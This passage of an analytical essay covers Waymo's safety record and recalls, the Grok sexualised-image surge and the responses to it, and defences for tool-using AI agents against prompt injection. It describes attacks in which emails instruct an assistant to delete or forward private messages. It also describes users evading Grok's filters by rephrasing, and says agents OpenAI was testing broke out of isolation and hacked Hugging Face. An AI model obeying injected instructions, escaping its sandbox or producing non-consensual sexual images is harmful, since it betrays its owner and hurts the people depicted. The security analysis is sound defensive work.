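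The human benchmark is more open to dispute because it includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Waymo's cars could beat it without matching a sober professional in a new vehicle. An insurance study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, with Waymo's collaboration, accounts for the age of the cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. No public data allow the same comparison with taxi drivers.

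The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* reports two other objections from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, along with Waymo's replies. One is that robotaxis often drive empty, with nobody inside to injure. Only 32.3 million of the 61.5 million miles Waymo drove in California between 2023 and September 2025 were with passengers. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags go off in an empty car too. The second reply is convincing, since airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes.

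The group also points out that Waymo has driven a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year. This hardly matters for injuries, because the precision of the estimate depends on how many crashes Waymo's cars have had, not on their share of national traffic. The objection is right about deaths, and Waymo concedes that it has too few miles to judge them separately. About 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, or one for every 80 million miles. At that rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would produce about 3.4 deaths, but there would still be about a one in thirty chance of none. Even a record with no deaths would therefore be only borderline evidence that Waymo's cars have a lower death rate.

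All these comparisons cover only surface streets, because Waymo has few freeway miles. They do not help assess the faults that led California to restrict the company in 2026.

### Recalls and the freeway ban

A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus endangers children but usually hits nobody, so most of these violations don't appear in crash statistics. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 of them, including one with a student still in the road, and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 and filed a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles the next month. At least five of the Austin violations happened after Waymo had told the district about a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry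 on 9 November 2026 into whether the recall had worked, because most of the known incidents came after the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, which may mean that later changes fixed the problem. NHTSA is separately investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

Waymo's freeway service followed a similar course. In May 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways in several markets while it improved how its cars handled construction zones, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. In June Waymo recalled about 3,900 cars because some had driven past ramp-closure signs or between cones in active construction zones. It later resumed freeway service, and in August the CPUC (2026) approved its safety plan for a larger area of California.

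Between 1 October and 6 November, eight cars entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, but three days later three more cars entered closed lanes, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, which cites the federal filing. On 11 November, the DMV declared Waymo's driverless freeway driving an imminent hazard and banned it statewide. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

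None of the 11 cars hit anyone, but construction workers would have had little protection if one had. On 19 November Waymo filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on a permanent remedy the next day. A second recall concerned a car that stopped for a police officer's signal, then drove on after passing traffic hid the officer, and hit another vehicle. Waymo had finished the update for that recall on 6 November.

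Waymo's safeguards thus seem to work better overall than against specific faults. Its cars injure far fewer people than expected at the benchmark rate, but school-bus violations and closed-lane incidents both continued after the company had announced a correction. The rule on open recalls seems to let the DMV suspend every recalled Waymo car in California, but if human drivers then covered the same miles at the benchmark rate, there would be 31 more injury crashes for every 10 million miles, based on the worked example above. The DMV's decision to ban the cars only from freeways suits Waymo's record better, because it removes the known hazard and keeps most of the benefit. In 2023 the DMV had no formal power to impose such a restriction on Cruise.

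### Why a chatbot is harder to license and measure

California had few companies to deal with, since only three have ever received a driverless deployment permit. Their cars drive on public streets, where police and residents can see them. After the suspension, people in San Francisco could not have used a VPN to summon a Cruise car from another state, the way Italians used VPNs to reach ChatGPT.

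As with robotaxis, a few large companies run the most popular hosted chatbots, and each can stop its service at least as quickly as Waymo can stop its cars. But OpenAI needed no licence to launch ChatGPT. Under a permit system, which some people propose for frontier models, a company has to satisfy the regulator before it starts and again before it resumes after a suspension.

Harm from a chatbot is also harder to count than harm from a robotaxi. An injury crash has a date, a place and a victim, and regulators can calculate crashes per mile and use police records to compare that rate with human drivers'. A person may never learn that a chatbot has spread a false story about them, and there is no accepted rate at which humans give bad advice to compare with a chatbot's. A law could fix some of this by making chatbot providers report certain incidents and their total number of conversations.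 Regulators had little idea how often robotaxis blocked the streets until they made companies report it.

A downloaded model has no single operator to make such reports or correct it. When a Waymo car drove into a flooded road on 20 April 2026, the company updated all 3,791 affected vehicles the same day. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* attributes the same-day update to Waymo's ownership of the entire fleet. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version just as quickly, but each user decides whether to install it.

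## Grok's image editing and the attempts to restrict it

Elon Musk's company xAI runs its chatbot, Grok, as a hosted service, so it can correct Grok for every user at once, much as Waymo updates its cars. From late December 2025, people used Grok to make sexual images of real women and children on a very large scale. Over the next two weeks, xAI restricted the feature in steps, three Asian governments blocked Grok, and regulators in several countries began investigating. Grok soon posted far fewer of these images in public, but it kept making them in private.

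xAI also owned X, the social network formerly called Twitter, where Grok has a public account. Anyone could reply to a stranger's photo, tag the account and ask it to put the woman in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture for everyone to see. People had made such requests since at least May 2025. The surge followed the launch of one-click image editing in late December, according to Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images*. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson found in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), an analysis for The New York Times.

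### How many of the images were sexual

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January, and used an AI tool to identify the sexualised ones. People also reviewed the images that seemed to show children. CCDH then scaled up the counts, with each sampled image representing about 231 images on X. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the resulting figures.

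| Kind of image | Count in the sample | Estimated total | 95% range from sampling error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised, all ages | 12,995 (65%) | 3,002,712 | 2.97 to 3.03 million |
| Sexualised and apparently of a child | 101 (0.5%) | 23,338 | about 19,000 to 28,000 |

The ranges, from standard binomial and Poisson calculations, are narrow because the sample was large, but the definition of a sexualized image matters more. CCDH counted any photorealistic person in a sexual pose, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. It did not look at the users' prompts, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, so the total includes invented people as well as real ones. The number of images made from a real person's photo without consent is unknown.

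Two other analyses suggest that CCDH's figure is roughly the right size. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women, which comes to 1.8 million overall. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2025), a report for the research group AI Forensics, examined a separate 20,000 images from the week before and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. Women made up 81% of those people, so the share for women alone was roughly 43%, close to Conger and colleagues' figure. The gap between their 1.8 million and CCDH's 3 million is therefore probably due more to differences in whom and what each group counted than to any disagreement about the images.

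All three analyses cover only what Grok posted publicly on X. Removal was slow. Of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample, 29% were still on X on 15 January, and even after X took down a post, anyone with the image's direct address could still open it.

### What each response changed

| Date in 2026 | Response | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 January | X lets only paying users request images from Grok's public account | Far fewer public images; free users can still edit photos by other routes |
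| 10–16 January | Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines block Grok | Blocks last between five days and about three weeks |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the British online-safety regulator, opens an investigation of X | No decision by mid-October |
| 14 January | X stops the public account from editing real people into revealing clothing, for all users | The public flood ends; Grok's app and website continue |
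| 16 January | California's attorney general orders X and xAI to stop generating non-consensual explicit images | Investigation still open in February |
| 26 January | The European Commission announces an investigation of X | The Commission says it will assess X's changes |
| 19 March | By this date, xAI limits image generation in the app and on the website to subscribers | Free users lose access there too |
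| 23 November | Virginia and Oregon sue | Cases pending |

The first restriction reduced the volume of images but left the harmful function available to paying subscribers. Victims and lawmakers called it insulting and ineffective (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). People without a subscription could also still digitally undress someone with X's edit button or in the Grok app. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) confirms that non-subscribers were still editing images after the change.

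The restriction of 14 January was stronger because it applied to everyone on X and limited what Grok would do rather than who could ask. xAI described it as "technological measures" against edits that put real people in clothing such as bikinis, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's public account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. X also promised to block such images elsewhere "where such content is illegal", but did not name the places.

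Governments that blocked Grok got commitments quickly. The Philippines lifted its block after five days, when xAI promised to remove specific tools that raised child-safety concerns. Malaysia followed two days later because X had added safety measures, and Indonesia restored access on 1 February. Residents could presumably have evaded the blocks with a VPN, as Italians did in 2023, but xAI still had a commercial reason to settle. It is hard to say how much the blocks achieved, because X had announced its main restriction two days before the Philippines acted, when Britain, California and others were also pressing it.

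Ofcom has stronger powers but must use them slowly. It contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal case on 12 January. The case concerns X's duties as a platform to assess risks before it changes its service, prevent people from seeing illegal images, take those images down quickly, and keep pornography from children, according to Mann's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If a serious breach continues, it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw, or internet providers to block the site. By October, Ofcom was deciding whether X had broken the law, and X had added restrictions to Grok and changed its age checks, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).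 The Privacy Commissioner of Canada was quicker, and found in June that Grok had violated Canadian privacy law.

### The Reuters test

Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested what Grok would still do after the January announcement. They gave it photos of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked it to put the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. The reporters invented a story for each request, often saying that the person had not agreed, was shy or had survived abuse.

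The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45, the reporter had warned that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 had said that the purpose was to degrade them. On 27 and 28 January Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests, a fall from 82% to 67%. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if xAI had changed nothing, and Reuters could not establish the cause. Across both periods Grok did not comply with 24 requests, and it called only seven of them inappropriate. In other cases it gave no answer, a generic error or a picture of someone else.

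The Reuters test showed that Grok often complied even when the prompt plainly stated that the person pictured did not consent. Reuters sent the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every one. A company could therefore build a safeguard against these requests with the technology of early 2026. The reporters did not ask for nudity or sex acts, so the test doesn't show how Grok handled those requests. Their prompts were also deliberately provocative, so the results don't measure how often ordinary users succeeded.

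xAI did not answer detailed questions about the results and repeatedly sent Reuters the message "Legacy Media Lies". In November the company gave a fuller account, after SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought it and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence. It stated that classifiers (programs that sort content into allowed and forbidden) screen every prompt and check every image, and that Grok's protections are designed to refuse requests for explicit images of minors or real people. This does not contradict the Reuters test, because a picture of an unwilling colleague in an oily bikini may not count as explicit.

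### The two state lawsuits

The company made that statement on 23 November 2026, the day Virginia and Oregon sued it. They were the first states to sue, although more than a dozen individuals already had (The Straits Times, *Virginia, Oregon sue Musk’s SpaceX*). Both states rely on consumer-protection law and accuse the company of misleading people about Grok's safety while promoting a "spicy mode" for sexual content. They want damages, penalties and court orders requiring the company to stop breaking state law. Virginia seeks up to $2,500 per violation (Blair and Lewis, 2026, *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*). It is unclear whether a court would count each image as a violation, but if it did, even a small fraction of CCDH's total would produce a very large sum.

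Much of Oregon's complaint alleges that best practices were missing. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) lists these as adequate attempts to misuse the system before release, filters on prompts and outputs, independent evaluations, and monitoring of the tricks users develop to get past the rules. If the state wins on this point, companies could be liable for omitting measures that are now mostly voluntary.

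Oregon notes that reports of suspected child exploitation from xAI and X to the American clearing house for such cases rose from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the rise could reflect better detection rather than more abuse. A more damaging allegation is that xAI sent more than 135,000 reports from 2025 onwards, but fewer than 13,500 were initially actionable. The rest allegedly lacked information investigators needed.

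### Refusing requests, removing a feature, suspending the service

xAI had three ways to stop the abuse itself, and they differ in what they would have cost people who used Grok lawfully.

It could refuse some requests, as it eventually did on X. This restricts lawful users least, though it would still stop a swimwear shop from making an edit its model had agreed to. However, the filter can fail to recognise a bad request. Grok cannot determine from a photo whether the person in it has consented, and users who learn that it blocks "bikini" will ask for a leotard. A stricter rule, such as refusing to change the clothing of any real person, would be harder to evade but would block more harmless edits.

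xAI could instead have removed image editing until it had a filter that worked. People would have lost the ability to restore old family photos or change a background, while Grok continued to answer questions and write text. The figures from before the surge give a rough idea of the loss on X. Grok was then posting about 35,000 images a day, some of them already sexual, compared with almost 490,000 a day after 31 December. By this measure, switching off the feature on 1 January would have cost ordinary users a few hundred thousand public images over nine days and prevented at least 1.8 million sexualised ones. Lawful private use in the app would add to the cost, but so would abusive private use to the benefit.

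Suspending Grok altogether would have stopped the same images, but it would also have cut off far more users, because about 117 million people a month were using Grok's AI features by the end of March. The three Asian governments in effect chose this for their own residents, probably for the practical reason that a government can order internet providers to block a whole service, but only xAI could turn off a single function. Apple and Google could have removed Grok from their app stores, as they had removed other "nudifying" apps, but Engadget found in late January that neither had done so.

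On this evidence, xAI should have removed the feature and brought it back with tested filters. Instead, it kept the feature available while adding restrictions one at a time, so each gap became visible only when someone exploited it.

### Whether people would simply use something else

The main objection to restricting Grok is that other tools can do the same thing, including image models that anyone can download. *Deepfakes on Demand*, an Oxford Internet Institute study by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), counted 34,439 models that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. These models, built to depict particular people, were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Some of the subjects were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

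Such models take little data and time to make. Most are small add-on files for an open-weight image generator. They are made by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra numbers and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. Online guides claim that about 20 photos, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory are enough. In a second part of the study, Hawkins and colleagues hand-labelled 15,349 variants of two popular generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux. About 2,080 depicted identifiable people, and 96% of those targeted women.

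The study measured the supply of models, so its numbers give little direct evidence of harm. Download counts don't show how many people used a model or how many images they made, and the researchers did not run the models, for ethical reasons. Only 14.5% of the Civitai models were tagged "sexy" and far fewer "nude", but uploaders had reason to avoid such tags because the site banned sexual images of real people. That ban left a loophole because it applied less clearly to the models themselves than to the sample pictures advertising them. Civitai's bans seem to have worked where it enforced them actively. It blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images, and the researchers found no models designed to depict real-looking minors.

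In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai closed the loophole and banned models of real people. That July the news site 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face, a larger model-sharing site, where Hawkins and colleagues had found fewer than 200 at the end of 2024. The ban therefore moved part of the supply elsewhere, but 5,000 is about a seventh of the number they had counted on Civitai, and fewer people will use a model they have to hunt for. The ban could not remove copies already on people's computers. Hosted sites are more vulnerable than downloaded copies. MrDeepFakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people), also closed in May 2025, after a service provider stopped working with it.

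The Grok surge is evidence that not everyone restricted on Grok would switch to other tools. Downloadable models and nudifying apps had been available for years without producing nearly as many public images. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 sexualised Grok images an hour over one day in early January, 84 times the output of the five leading deepfake websites combined. By comparison, MrDeepFakes held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Most of the people who used Grok this way had apparently never installed a model, and it seems unlikely that they all did so when X tightened its rules.

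Unlike a model on a home computer, Grok also published the images it made, often in reply to the victim's own post. Restricting the public account removed that public humiliation, even if some users carried on in private. The restriction helps less against people determined to make the worst material. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, reported that people had used Grok's standalone app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. Indicator's briefing also describes Telegram users swapping tips. Images can also do damage without reaching millions of people. A mother in Pennsylvania told Silverman that a boy at her daughter's school had allegedly used a different app to make sexualised videos of five girls.

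Restricting an easy-to-use public tool like Grok therefore probably reduces harm, mainly by stopping casual abuse and public display of the images. The size of the reduction is unknown because nobody has measured how many Grok users moved to other tools. Much of the reduction also depends on other large chatbots continuing to refuse these requests, because a person turned away by Grok would find ChatGPT easier to try than a downloaded model.

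### The EU's ban from December 2026

The EU has responded by amending the AI Act to ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act applies to companies that supply AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based, so xAI cannot avoid it by operating from the United States. It also applies to deployers, and its exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices.

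However, the ban does not apply to private users, including anyone who runs a downloaded model at home. Only criminal law can, as in Britain, where prosecutors can charge someone who creates such an image. The Act also treats a model as a component of an AI system, not as a system itself, so people may dispute whether the ban covers a LoRA file on a sharing site. For Grok, the harder question is what counts as "intimate". Many of the January images showed women in bikinis, and the ban would not cover those if a regulator read the word to mean nudity or sex acts.

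## Securing AI agents that use tools

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps by operating other software. It can do harm that its user neither requested nor noticed, whereas Grok's users asked for the harmful images. For example, an assistant might read its owner's email and be able to open private files and send messages. Anyone can then email the owner text that the assistant will read, and that text can change what the assistant does.

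The email assistant is hard to secure even though its owner directs it. People who expect good engineering to be enough often add that AI is safe as long as it remains a tool under human direction, and the assistant is a fair test of that claim.

### Tools and agents

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky accused the institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, of neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. By his definition, both calculate which action would best serve a given goal. A tool then displays that action, while an agent carries it out. Google Maps is a tool because it ranks the possible routes and shows the best one, which the driver may ignore. An email assistant that drafts a reply for its owner to send is also a tool, but it becomes an agent if it sends the reply itself. Karnofsky thought that programmers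 could separate calculating an action from carrying it out in nearly all software, and that even a very powerful AI would be far safer as a tool.

He considered the objection that people would build agents anyway to outrace their rivals. He answered that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that security measures should stop people from launching unsafe agents. That answer treats launching an agent as a reckless exception, but companies now sell agents as ordinary products. His proposal for data collection has aged better. Programmers would gradually give a tool more autonomy to collect data, and would remove human review of a step only once that step clearly worked.

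In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied that tools would lose out to agents, partly because agents are faster. If the owner's approval takes up half the time spent on each reply, even an infinitely fast model can only double the number of replies. In general, the speedup is at most 1/h, where h is the owner's share of the original time. As the model gets faster, approval takes up a larger share of the remaining time, so the owner gains more by no longer checking. Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent, because a system that chooses which data to examine or which experiment to run can learn more efficiently. This argument seems less certain, since language models got much of their ability from predicting fixed collections of text.

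The economic argument has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, likewise says that AI companies are building agents because their users want them. Gwern allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but he also points out that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. An owner who clicks "send" on every draft without reading it still has a tool by Karnofsky's definition, but has lost most of the safety.

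In November 2026, Dario Amodei complained that rival executives repeat "just a tool" without changing their products, which he called "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", according to Business Today's *Should humans hand over decisions to AI?*. He did not name the executives, which makes the charge hard to check. Anthropic also automates plenty of its own work. It reported in its stock-market filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, according to The Straits Times. Amodei still has a point, because whether an assistant is a tool depends on what it can do without asking, and a company can change that in the product. He also distinguishes automating a task from handing over control of society. That distinction matters for politics, but it does not help the owner of the email assistant, because automating a single task like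 answering email is enough to create the security problem.

### How an email becomes a command

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes a hypothetical attack in which a stranger sends an email with instructions for the recipient's AI assistant to delete all of the recipient's messages. Security specialists call it prompt injection when an agent follows instructions in text it reads while working. An attacker could gain more by instructing the assistant to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker.

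A language model receives the developer's rules, the owner's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of text. It then predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), adds it to the sequence and repeats. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that nothing in this process inherently separates commands from material to read. Developers can mark the email as data, or train the model to give the owner's words priority. Both make an attack less likely to work, but neither guarantees that the model will ignore commands in the email.

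In a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C, a technical director there, contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never runs that text. The attack is now rare, but only after a decade of break-ins and data leaks. Language models have no equivalent fix, and David C thinks they may never have one. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" because an outsider can trick it into using its authority.

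He advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks because they cannot eliminate them. He writes that a system may not be a good use for a language model if its security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Following this advice sometimes means not deploying an agent.

### Limiting what the assistant can do

Least privilege means giving the assistant access only to what its task requires. An assistant that sorts newsletters doesn't need the owner's tax records or the ability to send messages. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. A stranger cannot open the owner's files, so the assistant should not be able to open them while handling the stranger's email. Passwords alone do not achieve this, because the assistant may log in as its owner.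 OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not determine which actions an agent may take, and tells companies to verify on whose behalf it is acting.

Isolation means running the agent in a sandbox, a separate environment with no route to anything valuable. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of a research agent that browses the web without any of the user's logged-in sessions. Isolation helps an email assistant less, because the mailbox it works in is itself valuable. Isolation can also fail, as it did when agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face.

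With human approval, the owner sees each message and its recipient before the assistant sends it. This protects the owner only if they read both. Meta concedes that users may confirm a warning blindly, and they probably do so more often after many harmless requests. Asking only about new recipients and attachments would interrupt the owner less, but an attack that looked like routine correspondence would get through.

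Logging can reveal an attack, although it does not block one. David C suggests recording enough of the model's inputs, outputs and use of tools to identify suspicious activity. An attacker will probably need several attempts to find wording that works, and failed tool calls may expose the early attempts. The log may contain private email, so it needs protection too.

The voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lets the company choose among such measures, though following it would mean listing what the assistant can access and testing it with hostile email. David C's more definite advice for the NCSC is that developers should concentrate on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that blocks an action whatever the model's output. They should be wary of filters that look for known attack phrases, because attackers can always rephrase. They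 should also be wary of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

Meta's Rule of Two turns several of these measures into a test for agent designs. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision, such as human approval. The email assistant has all three, and Meta suggests a way to restrict each one. The table adds what the owner would lose under each restriction.

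| Property restricted | What the assistant can still do | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Read email from trusted senders, use private files and send messages | Help with email from anyone else |
| Private data | Read any email and send messages, in an environment that holds nothing sensitive | Replies that draw on the owner's own messages and files |
| Outside communication | Read everything, but send only to trusted recipients or after approval | Unattended replies to strangers |

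The last version is probably the most useful, since an owner who wants help with a full inbox can put up with approving some messages. Restricting input can still let in hostile emails, because a trusted friend may forward one or lose control of an account. An assistant without access to private data could still send spam, which Meta lists among the problems that its rule does not address, along with the agent's mistakes and misinformation in its answers. Even if the assistant sends nothing, a hostile email could make its summary false, and the owner might act on it.

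An agent can also move between versions during a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts with internet access, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

### Separating the plan from the email

Some researchers have gone further and restricted what the agent can do with the text it reads. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a set of such designs by 11 researchers, who deliberately prevent agents "from solving arbitrary tasks". The best-known design, CaMeL, comes from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich and builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to find the inspection date in the landlord's latest email and send it to a flatmate. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

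1. A planning model sees the owner's request but not the email. It writes a short program: fetch the landlord's latest email, extract the date, send the date to the flatmate.
2. A second model, which cannot use any tools, reads the email and extracts the date.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. Before each use of a tool, it checks the action against security policies, such as a rule against sending private data to people who may not see it.

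If the email also contains an instruction to forward the owner's bank statements, the second model may be misled by it, but that model cannot open or send anything, and the program has no step that opens or forwards the statements. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that untrusted text can affect which of the planned branches the program follows, but cannot add new ones. The text can still corrupt the data, so the flatmate may receive the wrong date. The policies guard against a related danger, in which an attacker uses a step already in the plan to leak private information.

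This protection makes some tasks impossible. If the owner asks the assistant to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the planner would have to read the email to write the steps, and CaMeL forbids that.

Researchers measure both sides of this trade-off with *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark that simulates settings such as an office with email and a calendar. It has 97 ordinary user tasks, 70 tools and 27 attacker goals, which combine into 629 attack tests. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes a rival defence of the same name, compares several defences on AgentDojo. The table gives the results for one of the three models tested, averaged over the benchmark's four settings.

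| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3% | 87.0% |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 30.8% | 83.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request after the untrusted text) | 14.4% | 86.3% |
| Progent (restricts the use of tools) | 5.4% | 82.1% |
| Kairos | 1.3% | 84.6% |
| CaMeL, with policies enforced | 0.4% | 40.4% |

CaMeL blocked almost every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks. Two other tests also found a large loss. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL and that the agent completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that the agent completed 18 of 48 tasks with policies enforced. All three papers promote competing designs, and *SecureClaw* used an adapted version of CaMeL, so their figures may somewhat understate its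 performance. But rivalry is unlikely to explain a loss this large in three separate tests.

Others describe a much smaller drop in task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls CaMeL's performance "comparable" to that of an undefended agent. The policies probably account for most of the difference. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, the paper's own agent completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies, and did about as well as CaMeL without them. TypeGuard, another system with similar policies, completed 15 of 21 tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. Its developers observe that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit", and suggest asking the user to confirm those. That would recover some of the lost tasks, but would again make security depend on whether the user reads the request.

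Whether the protection is worth the lost tasks depends on how often attacks occur and how much damage they do. According to the figures in *Kairos*, an agent using CaMeL completes 46.6 fewer of every 100 ordinary tasks, and 27.9 fewer of every 100 attempted attacks succeed. If one task in 1,000 encounters an attack, a successful attack would have to do about 0.466 ÷ (0.001 × 0.279) ≈ 1,670 times as much damage as a lost task before CaMeL was worth using. An attack on a hospital's mailbox could easily do that much damage, though an attack on a mailbox full of restaurant bookings might not.

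AgentDojo may also make agents look easier to defend than they are. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests them on less predictable tasks. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, completed about 80% of tasks under attack on AgentDojo but only 53.4% on AgentDyn, and the share of successful attacks rose from 1.9% to 9.0%. Planning ahead is also harder when an agent operates a whole computer. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such work averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 on AgentDojo.

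When agents delegate to other agents, one may also pass on untrusted text that the next treats as its user's instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues extended CaMeL to keep untrusted text separate from user instructions across agents. In their test, which enforced no policies, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with the extended design. The extension prevented agents from completing some tasks, but fewer with more capable models. This kind of security may therefore interfere less with agents' work as models improve, although the result does not show whether better models will also recover the tasks lost to strict policies.

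### Why a low failure rate may not be enough

An attacker who fails can send another email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, this chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts and about 99.3% after 500. To keep the total risk over 500 attempts below 1%, a defence would have to limit the success rate to about one in 50,000 attempts.

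AgentDojo has too few tests to establish a rate that low. Even if no attack succeeded in 629 tests, the true success rate could still be almost 0.5%. At that rate, an attacker making 500 independent attempts would have a more than 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Benchmark results also come from a fixed set of attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* notes that defences based on prompts or fine-tuning remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them.

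Real attempts are often not independent. If an attacker sends the same email 500 times to the same assistant, a model that ignored it once will usually ignore it again, so the true chance of a success could be far below 99.3%. In the extreme case, a defence always blocks 99% of possible emails and never blocks the other 1%. An attacker who repeats one randomly chosen email then has only a 1% chance of success, however many copies arrive. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to succeed. If the assistant's monitoring blocks the attacker after ten failed attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the overall chance of a success falls to 9.6%.

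If an attacker sends one email to each of a company's 500 users and each email has a 1% chance of succeeding, the expected number of successes is five, whether or not the attempts are independent. But because all the users have the same model, the successes may cluster, with none on most days and many once someone finds wording that works.

### OpenClaw

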